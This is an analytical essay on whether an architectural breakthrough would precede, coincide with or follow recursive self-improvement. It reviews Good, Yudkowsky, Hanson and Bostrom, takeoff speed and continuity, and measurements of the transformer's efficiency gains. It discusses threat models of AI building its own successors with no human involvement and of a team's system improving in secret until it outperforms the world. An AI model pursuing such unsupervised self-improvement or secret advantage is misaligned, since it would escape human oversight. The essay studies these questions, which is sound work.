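# Would a new AI architecture come before, during or after recursive self-improvement?

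## What do the terms mean, and in what order could the events come?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965, and AI companies now publish reports on how close they think it is. Many accounts of where it would lead also include the discovery of a new architecture, a new design for the computation inside an AI model. In these accounts, the discovery usually happens during self-improvement or as a result of it, but either could happen without the other. Their order bears on whether takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, would be gradual or sudden.

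### Architecture, training, scale and paradigm

Nearly all of today's leading language models use one architecture, the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time. A transformer processes a whole passage in parallel during training, which suits chips that do many calculations at once and therefore suits training on enormous amounts of text. At each layer of the computation, a word can also draw information directly from other words, however far away they are. The transformer is the usual example of an architectural breakthrough, meaning a new architecture that gives far more capability for the same resources, or capabilities that the old one could not reach.

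Other improvements left the transformer mostly unchanged. Some changed the training method. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model towards the kind that people preferred. In reasoning training, a model works at length through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the training reinforces the working that led to a correct result. A simpler change is to make the model larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as GPT-2 had the year before, with almost the same design.

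A paradigm is a whole approach to building AI, covering the architecture, the training method and the source of data. The paradigm changed when the field moved from rules that programmers wrote by hand to networks that learn from examples. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the current paradigm, in which developers train a large transformer to predict human-written text, fine-tune it in several stages, freeze its parameters, and let it do extra computation, or "thinking", when someone uses it. The report's candidates for a future paradigm change include networks of spiking neurons on brain-like chips, and training by trial and reward from the start.

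The line between a new architecture and a new paradigm is unclear. The DeepMind team counts "completely novel architectures" as paradigm shifts, yet it classes Mamba and S4 as evolutions of the current paradigm. The computation these two architectures need grows in proportion to the length of a text, while the computation for the transformer's central operation grows with the square of the length. The team also describes the sparse mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as an innovation that lets scaling continue for longer. Plenty of architectural change is therefore routine, and the claims about takeoff concern the rare architecture that brings a large gain.

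One measure of such gains is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a system needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it improved roughly threefold a year over the last decade, based on the computation needed to match a well-known image recognition system from 2012. A new architecture can raise algorithmic efficiency, but so can better training or cleaner data, and we can't tell from the yearly figure alone which of them caused the improvement.

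### Grades of recursive self-improvement

At the lowest grade, AI is a tool. Human researchers choose the question and judge the answer, while AI writes some of the code, tunes settings or helps lay out a chip. This creates feedback, but the effect can be tiny, far too small to call an explosion. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use when its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The staff would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast as the last one.

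At the middle grade, AI does most of the work and people direct it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pictures a company of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder. People can still slow such a company down, and human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The highest grade is an AI system that designs and builds its successor alone. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark on the prospect of each version of Claude being built by the previous one, with no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this grade and adds, "We are not there yet". Scientific American described the same announcement using a weaker condition, that AI would build its successors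 "with little human input". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the term to the entire range, from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and even to loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement has therefore already begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, even if both agree on the facts.

Evidence for a low grade of recursive self-improvement does not establish a higher one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three claims: that AI assists research, that each improvement strengthens this assistance, and that the process can sustain itself with little human direction. A faster coding assistant supports only the first, since the next experiment may still have to wait for scarce chips. Outsiders may also struggle to tell which grade a company has reached. According to *When AI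 Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

"Recursive self-improvement" covers a program that rewrites its own code, an AI system that builds an entirely new one, and a large system of AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and data centres that improves its own products from one round to the next. The word "self" suggests only the first. Genewein and colleagues call the "self" purely structural, meaning that the output of the process feeds back into it.

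They also distinguish three routes by which this can happen. AI systems can produce better designs and code, including architectures. They can produce data, tools and written results from which later systems learn. Or they can divide labour among themselves and put the resources they save into further growth. The distinction matters for the question of order because only the first route involves new architectures. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman play at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, while its architecture stayed fixed. This loop of improvement was confined to board games, however, and its gains levelled off.

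### Speed and continuity

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Continuity is a separate property that depends on the size of the steps in capability. In a gradual takeoff, a slightly weaker system is in use before each new level of capability arrives. A discontinuous takeoff includes a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

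An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose AI has been gaining 12 points a year on some capability scale, and takeoff covers 120 points, or ten years of progress at that rate.

| | What happens | Length of takeoff | Largest step, in progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and gradual | A new release every week, each 3 points better than the last | 40 weeks | 3 months |
| Slower and discontinuous | 12 points a year for five years, then one release that adds 60 points | 5 years | 5 years |

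The gradual takeoff is over in less than a sixth of the time. It would still be frightening to live through, but at any point the best system would closely resemble one that people had been using the week before.

Weekly releases are a generous assumption, though. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. If the company in the top row could release nothing between full training runs, the same 120 points would arrive in three steps of 40, each worth more than three years of the old progress. Fine-tuning takes much less time and could provide some smaller steps in between. But if the company kept its intermediate systems secret, everyone else would see a jump. Speed and continuity are separate measures, but a very fast process needs very frequent releases to stay gradual.

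Older writing often uses "slow" to mean "gradual", which has caused a lot of confusion. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, people who argue for a slow or fast takeoff turn out, when pressed, to mean something quite different from what their listeners assumed. Another essay is titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. For example, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on a personal wiki, lists the "slow takeoff" of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as having an intelligence explosion and no discontinuity. Christiano measures gradualness by successive doublings of the world economy. Forethought's "gradual scenario" begins at the pace of 2020 to 2024 and ends with doublings every few months or less.

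Conversely, a jump could happen without self-improvement, a case that *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* analyzes separately. An AI system might do very little until its last missing part is added, like a machine missing a gear. Or there might be an overhang, a stock of unused resources, such as chips, that a new method could exploit at once.

### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a simple way to think about what drives takeoff. The rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

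$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here I is the system's intelligence and t is time. Optimization power, O, is the effort that human researchers or AI put into improving the system. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence further.

An architectural breakthrough lowers recalcitrance, the bottom of the fraction, while automated research raises effort, the top. If effort and recalcitrance are both 100, progress is one unit a year. A new architecture that makes every further step ten times easier cuts recalcitrance to 10 and raises the pace to ten units a year. Automated research that multiplies effort by ten on the old architecture also gives ten units a year. If both happen, effort is 1,000 and recalcitrance is 10, so the pace is 100 units a year. Because the effects multiply, a scenario with both events looks much more dramatic than a scenario with one.

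The example depends on the new architecture making all later steps easier. The architecture might instead deliver one large gain and leave the following steps as hard as before, so the pace would spike and then fall back. Once AI does much of the research, a fall in recalcitrance also soon raises optimization power, because a better architecture makes the AI better at research. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

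Recalcitrance can also rise. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, Benthall (2017) compares two cases in which effort grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, because the system makes the easy discoveries first, the pace of improvement stays constant and there is no explosion. Benthall does not claim that the second case must happen, only that the argument for an explosion depends on its not happening. Modellers often express the balance between effort and recalcitrance as a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. A closed loop of AI improving AI speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

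Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of his quantities. *What is optimization power, formally?* also objects that he defines optimization power only through the relation itself, which makes the relation close to a tautology. That is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to calculate a date from the relation. It matters less for the question of order, where we only need the relation to sort causes.

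### Four orders of events

The transformer obviously came before today's automated research, so the breakthrough at issue is the next one. It could stand in four relations to recursive self-improvement:

1. The breakthrough comes first. People, perhaps with AI as a tool, find a new architecture, and self-improvement takes off on top of it. Recalcitrance falls, then optimization power rises.
2. The two come together, within the same short period.
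3. Self-improvement comes first and the breakthrough is a later product of it. Systems that still run on transformers take over the research and eventually design their own replacement.
4. Self-improvement runs with no breakthrough. The gains come from data, training, scale and a long series of small changes to the transformer.

The order a forecaster expects depends partly on which grade of self-improvement they mean. If using AI as a tool counts, self-improvement is already under way and no future architecture can come before it. If the term means AI that builds its successor alone, all four orders remain possible. Someone could expect a breakthrough after AI takes over most of the work but before it works unsupervised, and two readers with different definitions would classify that forecast differently.

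"Together" is the most ambiguous of the four orders, because it describes when the two events happen but not why. If both happened in the same year, one might have caused the other. A new architecture might have supplied an ability that automated researchers had lacked, such as learning continually from experience, which Genewein and colleagues list among the things missing from current models. Or automated researchers might have found the new architecture within months of starting work, which would be the third order happening quickly.

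The two events could also share a cause. More computing power would let developers run more AI researchers and test more untried designs. A stall in scaling might also lead to both events. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may pursue paradigm shifts more intensely if scaling reaches a limit. That limit would also give developers a reason to use more AI labour on the problem. If the events share a cause, finding the architecture early would not necessarily bring self-improvement closer, but a shortage of chips would delay both.

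The two events might also happen in the same year by chance. If each were equally likely to happen in any of the same ten years, independently of the other, they would do so one time in ten.

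## Where does the idea that the two arrive together come from?

Most of the writing behind this assumption is older than the transformer. It starts with a short argument Good made in 1965 and takes its modern form in a 2008 debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then brought a version of it to a much larger audience. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all include a discovery in their accounts, but at different points.

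### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. This loop of self-improvement therefore produces new designs. In the fuller passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, Good adds that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make.

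"Unquestionably" is too strong for Good's argument. He gives a reason to think an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself, but he doesn't show by how much, or how long the next improvement would take.

Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could build the first machine. He offered his own theory of how groups of neurons represent meanings and memories. In his account, people therefore make the first discovery, and machines then make many more.

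Later writers often kept only one half of this idea. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond us. Their definition leaves open whether a new design is needed along the way. The Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, stressed the initial discovery. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that "will require new insight", and that faster chips would not solve it.

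### Insight and recursion in Yudkowsky's posts

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about "foom", their word for an AI system improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky gave five sources of sudden progress: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and "magic", by which he meant feats that nobody can foresee.

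Yudkowsky's November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* covers the first three. In a cascade, one advance opens the way to a different one, as farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, a step leads to more steps of the same kind. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The number k is the average number of further splits each split causes.

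Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006. At that value, a reaction that starts with 1,000 splits would grow to about 400,000 splits per round after ten thousand rounds. At 0.9994, it would fall to two or three per round. One more layer of uranium can make the difference between a reaction that dies out and one that grows, even though each round is almost the same as the one before.

Yudkowsky defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. An architectural breakthrough is an insight in this sense. Insights often set off cascades, but they don't cycle, because nobody can keep repeating Newton's step to get ever more powerful versions of calculus. In Yudkowsky's scheme, then, a breakthrough and a self-improving loop are separate, and either could produce a jump without the other.

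The next day he added recursion, in which a system improves the very part of itself that makes the improvements. In both of his main examples, the improvement stalled. The first is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run and can also make that code faster. Suppose a compiler makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for further speed-ups. After the second pass it is 24% faster than the original, and after the third 24.8%, but it never exceeds 25%, because each pass adds only a fifth of what the previous pass added.

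The second example, EURISKO, was a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. EURISKO became champion at the space-war game Traveller without ever having played against a human. Then it stopped improving, even though Lenat pruned its rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because EURISKO lacked insight, even though it had recursion.

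That diagnosis links the two ideas, because if recursion without insight stalls, explosive self-improvement needs a system that can have insights, including insights about AI. A week later Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the real explosion to start once an AI system could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a leading textbook on the subject as well as its own code. He guessed that this ability would appear around the time the system's architecture could handle roughly what humans handle. A good enough architecture, the ability to do AI research and the explosion would then all arrive at about the same time. He gave no argument for this timing and admitted that he didn't trust the intuition behind it.

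One reader replied that if an intelligence explosion couldn't begin until an AI could fundamentally change how AI is built, people might get years or decades of warning. Self-improvement would also start more gradually if developers added skills to the system one at a time.

The reactor analogy is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Fermi had a theory precise enough to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself, while nobody had a comparable theory for AI. Yudkowsky had conceded in the post that discoveries are too different from one another to measure in a common unit. Even after Fermi's reactor crossed the threshold, its output doubled only every two minutes, slowly enough for him to run it for 28 minutes without an explosion.

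### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report reprinted in his book with Hanson. He took the central question to be the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system can use its thinking to make its successor larger, faster or better designed, and the successor can then put more or better thinking into the next system. The parameter r measures the same kind of return. Architecture is only one of the things a system can improve, so a loop could in principle run for some time on larger and faster copies of the same design.

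Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns are good comes mostly from human evolution. Brains in the human line grew several times larger over a few million years, while natural selection, the process that shaped them, did not improve. The benefits of larger brains must have kept outweighing the drawbacks. He inferred that the returns on better brains do not fall steeply between apes and humans, and he saw no reason for them to start falling just above the human level.

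Hanson, by contrast, thinks humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture, which could take off past a threshold without much difference in brains. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and people mostly reflects what a population can accumulate, and is little evidence of what a better design is worth. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the true curve of returns. He proposed that each side state its assumptions about returns formally, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

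### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he found was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computers could help people build better computers, and he spent years trying to put the idea into practice. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

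Hanson argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as big ideas, and that these insights usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had failed for lack of a big idea, and doubted that even traveling through time to see modern software would have helped him much. Yudkowsky answered that the loop had been too weak. A mouse might make its user 10% better at some tasks, but it doesn't invent a better mouse on its own.

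These explanations are compatible, and Hanson's counts more against the idea of one decisive insight than against the idea of a loop. Automated researchers could be the large community that Engelbart lacked. If they could produce thousands of small insights, self-improvement could run without any architectural breakthrough, which is the fourth of the possible orders.

The two men also disagreed about EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He went on to build Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's view reasonable, and noted that it would make a foom driven by architecture less plausible. A reader commenting on MinibearRex's later summary of Hanson's post found Lenat's explanation implausible, because humans learn almost everything they know from a small set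 of starting instructions. The reader argued that if existing architectures really were good enough, a lack of computing power was the more likely explanation for slow learning.

Neither side was entirely right. Today's language models depend on an enormous amount of content, as Lenat and Hanson would have expected. But Hanson also expected AI that could use Cyc to arrive well before AI that could learn from ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc, using a new architecture and a great many chips.

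In *Is The City-ularity Near?* Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build one that is suddenly worth far more than New York, because a city works by getting many interdependent details right. He thought the same of minds. The comparison illustrates his position but doesn't settle whether minds are like cities in this respect.

His later posts turned this into a claim about all innovation. He calls progress "lumpy" when a few big improvements account for much of it. The alternative is what Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, describes as a slow and steady trickle. Lumpiness matters to Hanson because a big enough lump could put one team far ahead of everyone else. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he repeated that a sudden foom in one small system is unlikely "because innovation is rarely that lumpy".

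One of his tests uses citations. If we divide the citations each paper receives by the average for its field and year, the results for most fields fall on nearly the same curve. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his conclusion that academic progress, on this measure, is not lumpy in any field. Hanson half admitted a serious weakness in the measure, which is that citations may reflect how a paper ranks within its field. Every field would then look alike, whatever the true size of its advances. A reader of his blog raised a different problem, using the atomic bomb as an example. Each small step towards the bomb added nothing to the explosive yield until the steps together gave 22 kilotons.

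Yudkowsky's own counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than its predecessors. He pointed out that this happened without recursive self-improvement. Hanson replied that a single large event should hardly change anyone's estimate of how common such events are, although two in a row would change it more.

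Hanson stated the assumption most plainly in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argues against a scenario in which a small team finds a big innovation in AI architecture, the improved system helps the team find several related ones, and within days to months the system outperforms the rest of the world combined. He writes that believers in this scenario think a very powerful set of architectural innovations is still undiscovered, and that one team could find it first and keep it secret for long enough.

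He gives fifteen reasons for doubt, including that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research and that proposals for new architectures were becoming rarer. The transformer appeared a year later. This shows that the recent scarcity of new ideas was a poor guide to the next one, although one big architecture doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens. A commenter also complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

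Hanson did not rule out a breakthrough. In a proposal for three years of research, he listed three ways AI might first reach human-level abilities: copies of human brains running on computers, a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, or a "dramatic breakthrough in mind design architecture". He proposed to study the second. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likens the revolution Hanson expected to the agricultural and industrial ones, and treats the 2008 debate as the prelude to Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano.

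### Bostrom's missing insight

Bostrom gave the clearest case of a breakthrough that comes before recursive self-improvement in *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, human-level AI is delayed because programmers are missing one key insight. Once someone has it, the system might jump straight from below human level to far above it.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a system needs ten components and performs only as well as the weakest, and that human level is 50. Nine components have reached 100, but nobody knows how to build the tenth, which is stuck at 5, so the system performs at 5. An insight that takes the tenth component straight to 100 also takes the system from 5 to 100, past human level. The later the insight comes, the further ahead the other nine can get, and the bigger the jump.

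People supply the insight behind that leap, and self-improvement plays no part in it. A system far above human level would presumably be an excellent AI researcher, so a self-improvement loop could start soon afterwards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that a sudden takeoff needs no self-improvement.

The toy model also shows two ways the case could fail. If a partial version of the insight took the tenth component to 20, and later versions took it to 40 and 70, the system would pass through human level in ordinary steps. And if four or five components were lagging, no single insight would help much. Hanson made roughly this second objection in his 2014 reply to Bostrom. He argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Bostrom had presented his case only as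 a possibility, and the objection doesn't rule it out, but it does make the case harder to treat as the expected outcome.

### What they argued for and what they assumed

These authors did argue for the separate parts of the story. Good gave a reason to think that a machine better than any human designer could design its own successors. Yudkowsky made a case that improving intelligence brings good returns, and that one insight can make a wide range of problems easier to solve. His claim that recursion fizzles without insight is less well supported, because it relies heavily on EURISKO, whose creator drew the opposite lesson.

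Early writers on recursive self-improvement assumed that an AI able to do AI research would need a new kind of design. In 2008 this was hardly controversial, because no existing system came close to doing such research, and further work on the same designs looked hopeless. As a result, these writers hardly considered a system with an existing architecture that gradually learns to do research while human researchers keep working alongside it.

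They also barely explain why large discoveries would remain to be made once the loop begins. If the insight that made the first capable system possible was the last big one, automated researchers would have only thousands of small improvements left to find, much as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky thought that a smarter mind would find shortcuts we can't imagine. He may be right, but the surprising discoveries of the past don't show that the next one will be a new architecture.

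The timing is the least argued part of the idea. Bostrom's argument depends on the insight coming first, and in Good's account, machines make their discoveries after people have made theirs. Only Yudkowsky, going on a hunch, placed a human-level architecture at about the same time as the start of the intelligence explosion.

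## How large and how sudden were past changes of architecture?

The history of AI now includes a change of architecture large enough to test Hanson's view that innovation is rarely lumpy. In the years after 2017, most language researchers switched from LSTM networks to transformers. Estimates of the gain range from the equivalent of about 3 times the computing power to about 350 times. Part of that range is ordinary uncertainty, but much of it arises because the gain seems to depend on how much computation a developer uses.

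### From a running summary to attention

An LSTM ("long short-term memory") processes text in order and carries a running summary from each word to the next. At every step, adjustable gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. Suppose a story names a character in its opening line and refers to "him" 300 words later. An LSTM can connect the two only if the name has survived 300 updates to a summary of fixed size. Processing words in order also makes training slow.

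A transformer keeps a separate record for every word in the passage instead of a running summary. It scores the other words for their relevance to the current one and blends in information from them according to those scores. This operation, called attention, links "him" to the character's name in one step. By 2017, translation researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, for about three years. That year, Google's paper *Attention Is All You Need* showed that a network could do without the recurrent part.

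The transformer's effects took years to appear. Google's team built it for translation. OpenAI used the design for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public at the end of 2022. *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?*, written when GPT-4 was in the news, also lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and GitHub Copilot among the products that relied on transformers. Specialists therefore had two or three years to notice the change, and everybody else had about five. Developers also spent far more on training during those years, so the architecture was not the only cause of these effects.

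An influential early comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), measured how a model's loss changes as the model grows. Loss is a score that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next word. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the paper's curves for LSTMs and transformers differ, and he concludes that a very different learning algorithm could make today's curves irrelevant. The comparison covers only two architectures, too few to support such a broad conclusion, but it does establish that architecture can change the relation between size and performance.

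### How many years of progress was it worth?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to put the transformer on the same scale as all other improvements. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation to 231 of them. In simplified form, it looks like this:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

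L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and Y the year of publication, counted from a reference year Y₀. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first fraction shrinks as models get bigger, and the second as they train on more text. Both also shrink over time, which represents better methods. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months.

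"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that transformers have a loss 4.6% lower than other models. Loss falls very slowly as computation increases, so an LSTM-era design would need about 7.2 times the computation to make up the difference. Ordinary progress halves the computation needed for a given performance every eight months, so it would take nearly two years to produce a gain of that size.

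The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7, or from just over one year to almost four. The benchmark data are noisy, and better methods and bigger models tended to appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. The comparison also does not control for passage length. Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on passages longer than about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

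Their equation is also limited because it gives transformers the same proportional advantage at every size, so the estimated gain can grow only slightly. It rises from 6.6 times at 10²² training operations to 7.2 times at 10²⁵.

An older comparison by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown gave a much higher number. On a translation test, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model with 61 times less computation. Some of that gain may come from other improvements made in the three years between the two models.

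If the transformer had started an era of faster improvement, progress should be visibly faster after 2017. Ho and colleagues compared the pace of progress before and after several dates. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small when they split the data at other years. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but acknowledged that they could easily have missed a modest one with their data.

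### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a small modern transformer, such as the method for marking word order or the rule for adjusting parameters, with older versions. Each time, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most replacements increased it by less than a factor of two. Together, the newer components and the move from the LSTM to the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

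That left a puzzle, because the trend that Ho and colleagues measured implies a gain of about 22,000 times over roughly the same decade. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly each kind improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. For 2023, they estimate a gain of 352 times from moving from an LSTM to an early-style transformer.

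By contrast, in a comparison of an early-style transformer with a modern one, the two improved at nearly the same rate. The later components gave the modern one a fixed advantage.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an old design's loss, above some minimum that no model can beat, falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁷, where C is the computation spent on training. For a new design it falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·¹⁰. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new design's gain grows in proportion to C⁰·³, so it roughly doubles whenever computation rises tenfold. If the gain is 1.1 at 10¹⁷ operations, it develops like this:

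| Training computation for the old design | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 0.55× (the new design is worse) |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.1× |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.2× |
| 10²⁰ | 9× |
| 10²² | 35× |
| 10²⁴ | 140× |

A university team testing the new architecture at 10¹⁶ operations would have rejected it. At 10¹⁷ operations, the team would see a 10% saving in computation, which it might reasonably attribute to luck or to having tuned the new model more carefully than the old one. It might even prefer another change that halves the computation at every scale. For a company training at 10²⁴ operations, that change would still reduce computation by a factor of two, while the new architecture would reduce it by a factor of 140.

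The gain also grows as training computation increases, even if nobody changes the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the gain in the example would rise by about 50% a year, and anyone comparing each new model with an LSTM would record steady algorithmic progress. The team gives a similar case with a line of growing transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve when measured against ordinary transformers.

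A smooth yearly trend is therefore poor evidence that many small discoveries produced it. This team attributes 72% of the improvement in algorithms up to 2023 to the move to the transformer. (They count in doublings, so an improvement from 1 to 4 counts twice as much as one from 1 to 2.) They attribute most of the rest to correcting a mistake about how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text, which was not a change of architecture. They describe the history as long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture.

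These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, finds it plausible that gains grow with scale. But he calls it "heroically extrapolating" to draw conclusions about frontier models from experiments that used around 100,000 times less computation. The rate at which the gain grows might also change with scale.

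LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach's team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the progress they could explain. I trust the figure of 352 less than the finding that the gain grows.

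### When does a growing gain become a jump?

The transformer arrived when training runs were small, so developers gained its benefits gradually as they bought more chips. If it had been discovered only now, the first large transformer would have brought the whole gain at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that, in this case, even an awful implementation of a transformer in 2026 might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, while a good one would beat it by a factor of 1,000. An architecture discovered late can therefore cause a larger jump than it would have earlier. This is a form of overhang, because the chips needed to exploit the architecture are already in place.

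The same reasoning makes a very late discovery less likely. As the advantage grows, even careless experiments will reveal it. Forethought thinks the transformer probably could not have stayed undiscovered for long while computing power kept growing. But that depends on somebody testing untried designs at large scale, which is expensive.

### Was there a long tail of improvements?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives small discoveries even less weight than Gundlach and colleagues do. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and good settings for it, have probably added up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that algorithmic progress is now much faster, at about fourfold a year.

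Byrnes accepts that language models have improved enormously, but he puts most of the improvement in other categories: better training data, longer usable passages, new kinds of training such as human feedback and reasoning, and engineering that gets more out of the chips. He thinks the engineering has a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. He also suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. If a company adds chips, loses efficiency because the chips have to exchange more data, and then recovers it, the recovery may look like algorithmic progress even though it only restores the earlier efficiency.

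As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how that 600-fold saving might break down:

- cheaper hardware: 6×
- better learning algorithms: 5×
- engineering for the particular setup: 2.5×
- better data: 8×

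These factors are his guesses, and many other combinations would multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is compatible with the saving. He says he has no experience of training language models.

Several readers thought Byrnes had missed a great deal. One pointed out that the 2025 experiments covered only a handful of components, and listed more than a dozen newer techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. This reader estimated that one of these techniques, a training method called Muon, is alone worth about a factor of two. After such comments, Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5 times to ten times. One of the 2025 paper's authors replied that newer techniques were important but outside its scope, because it was meant to explain progress only up to 2023.

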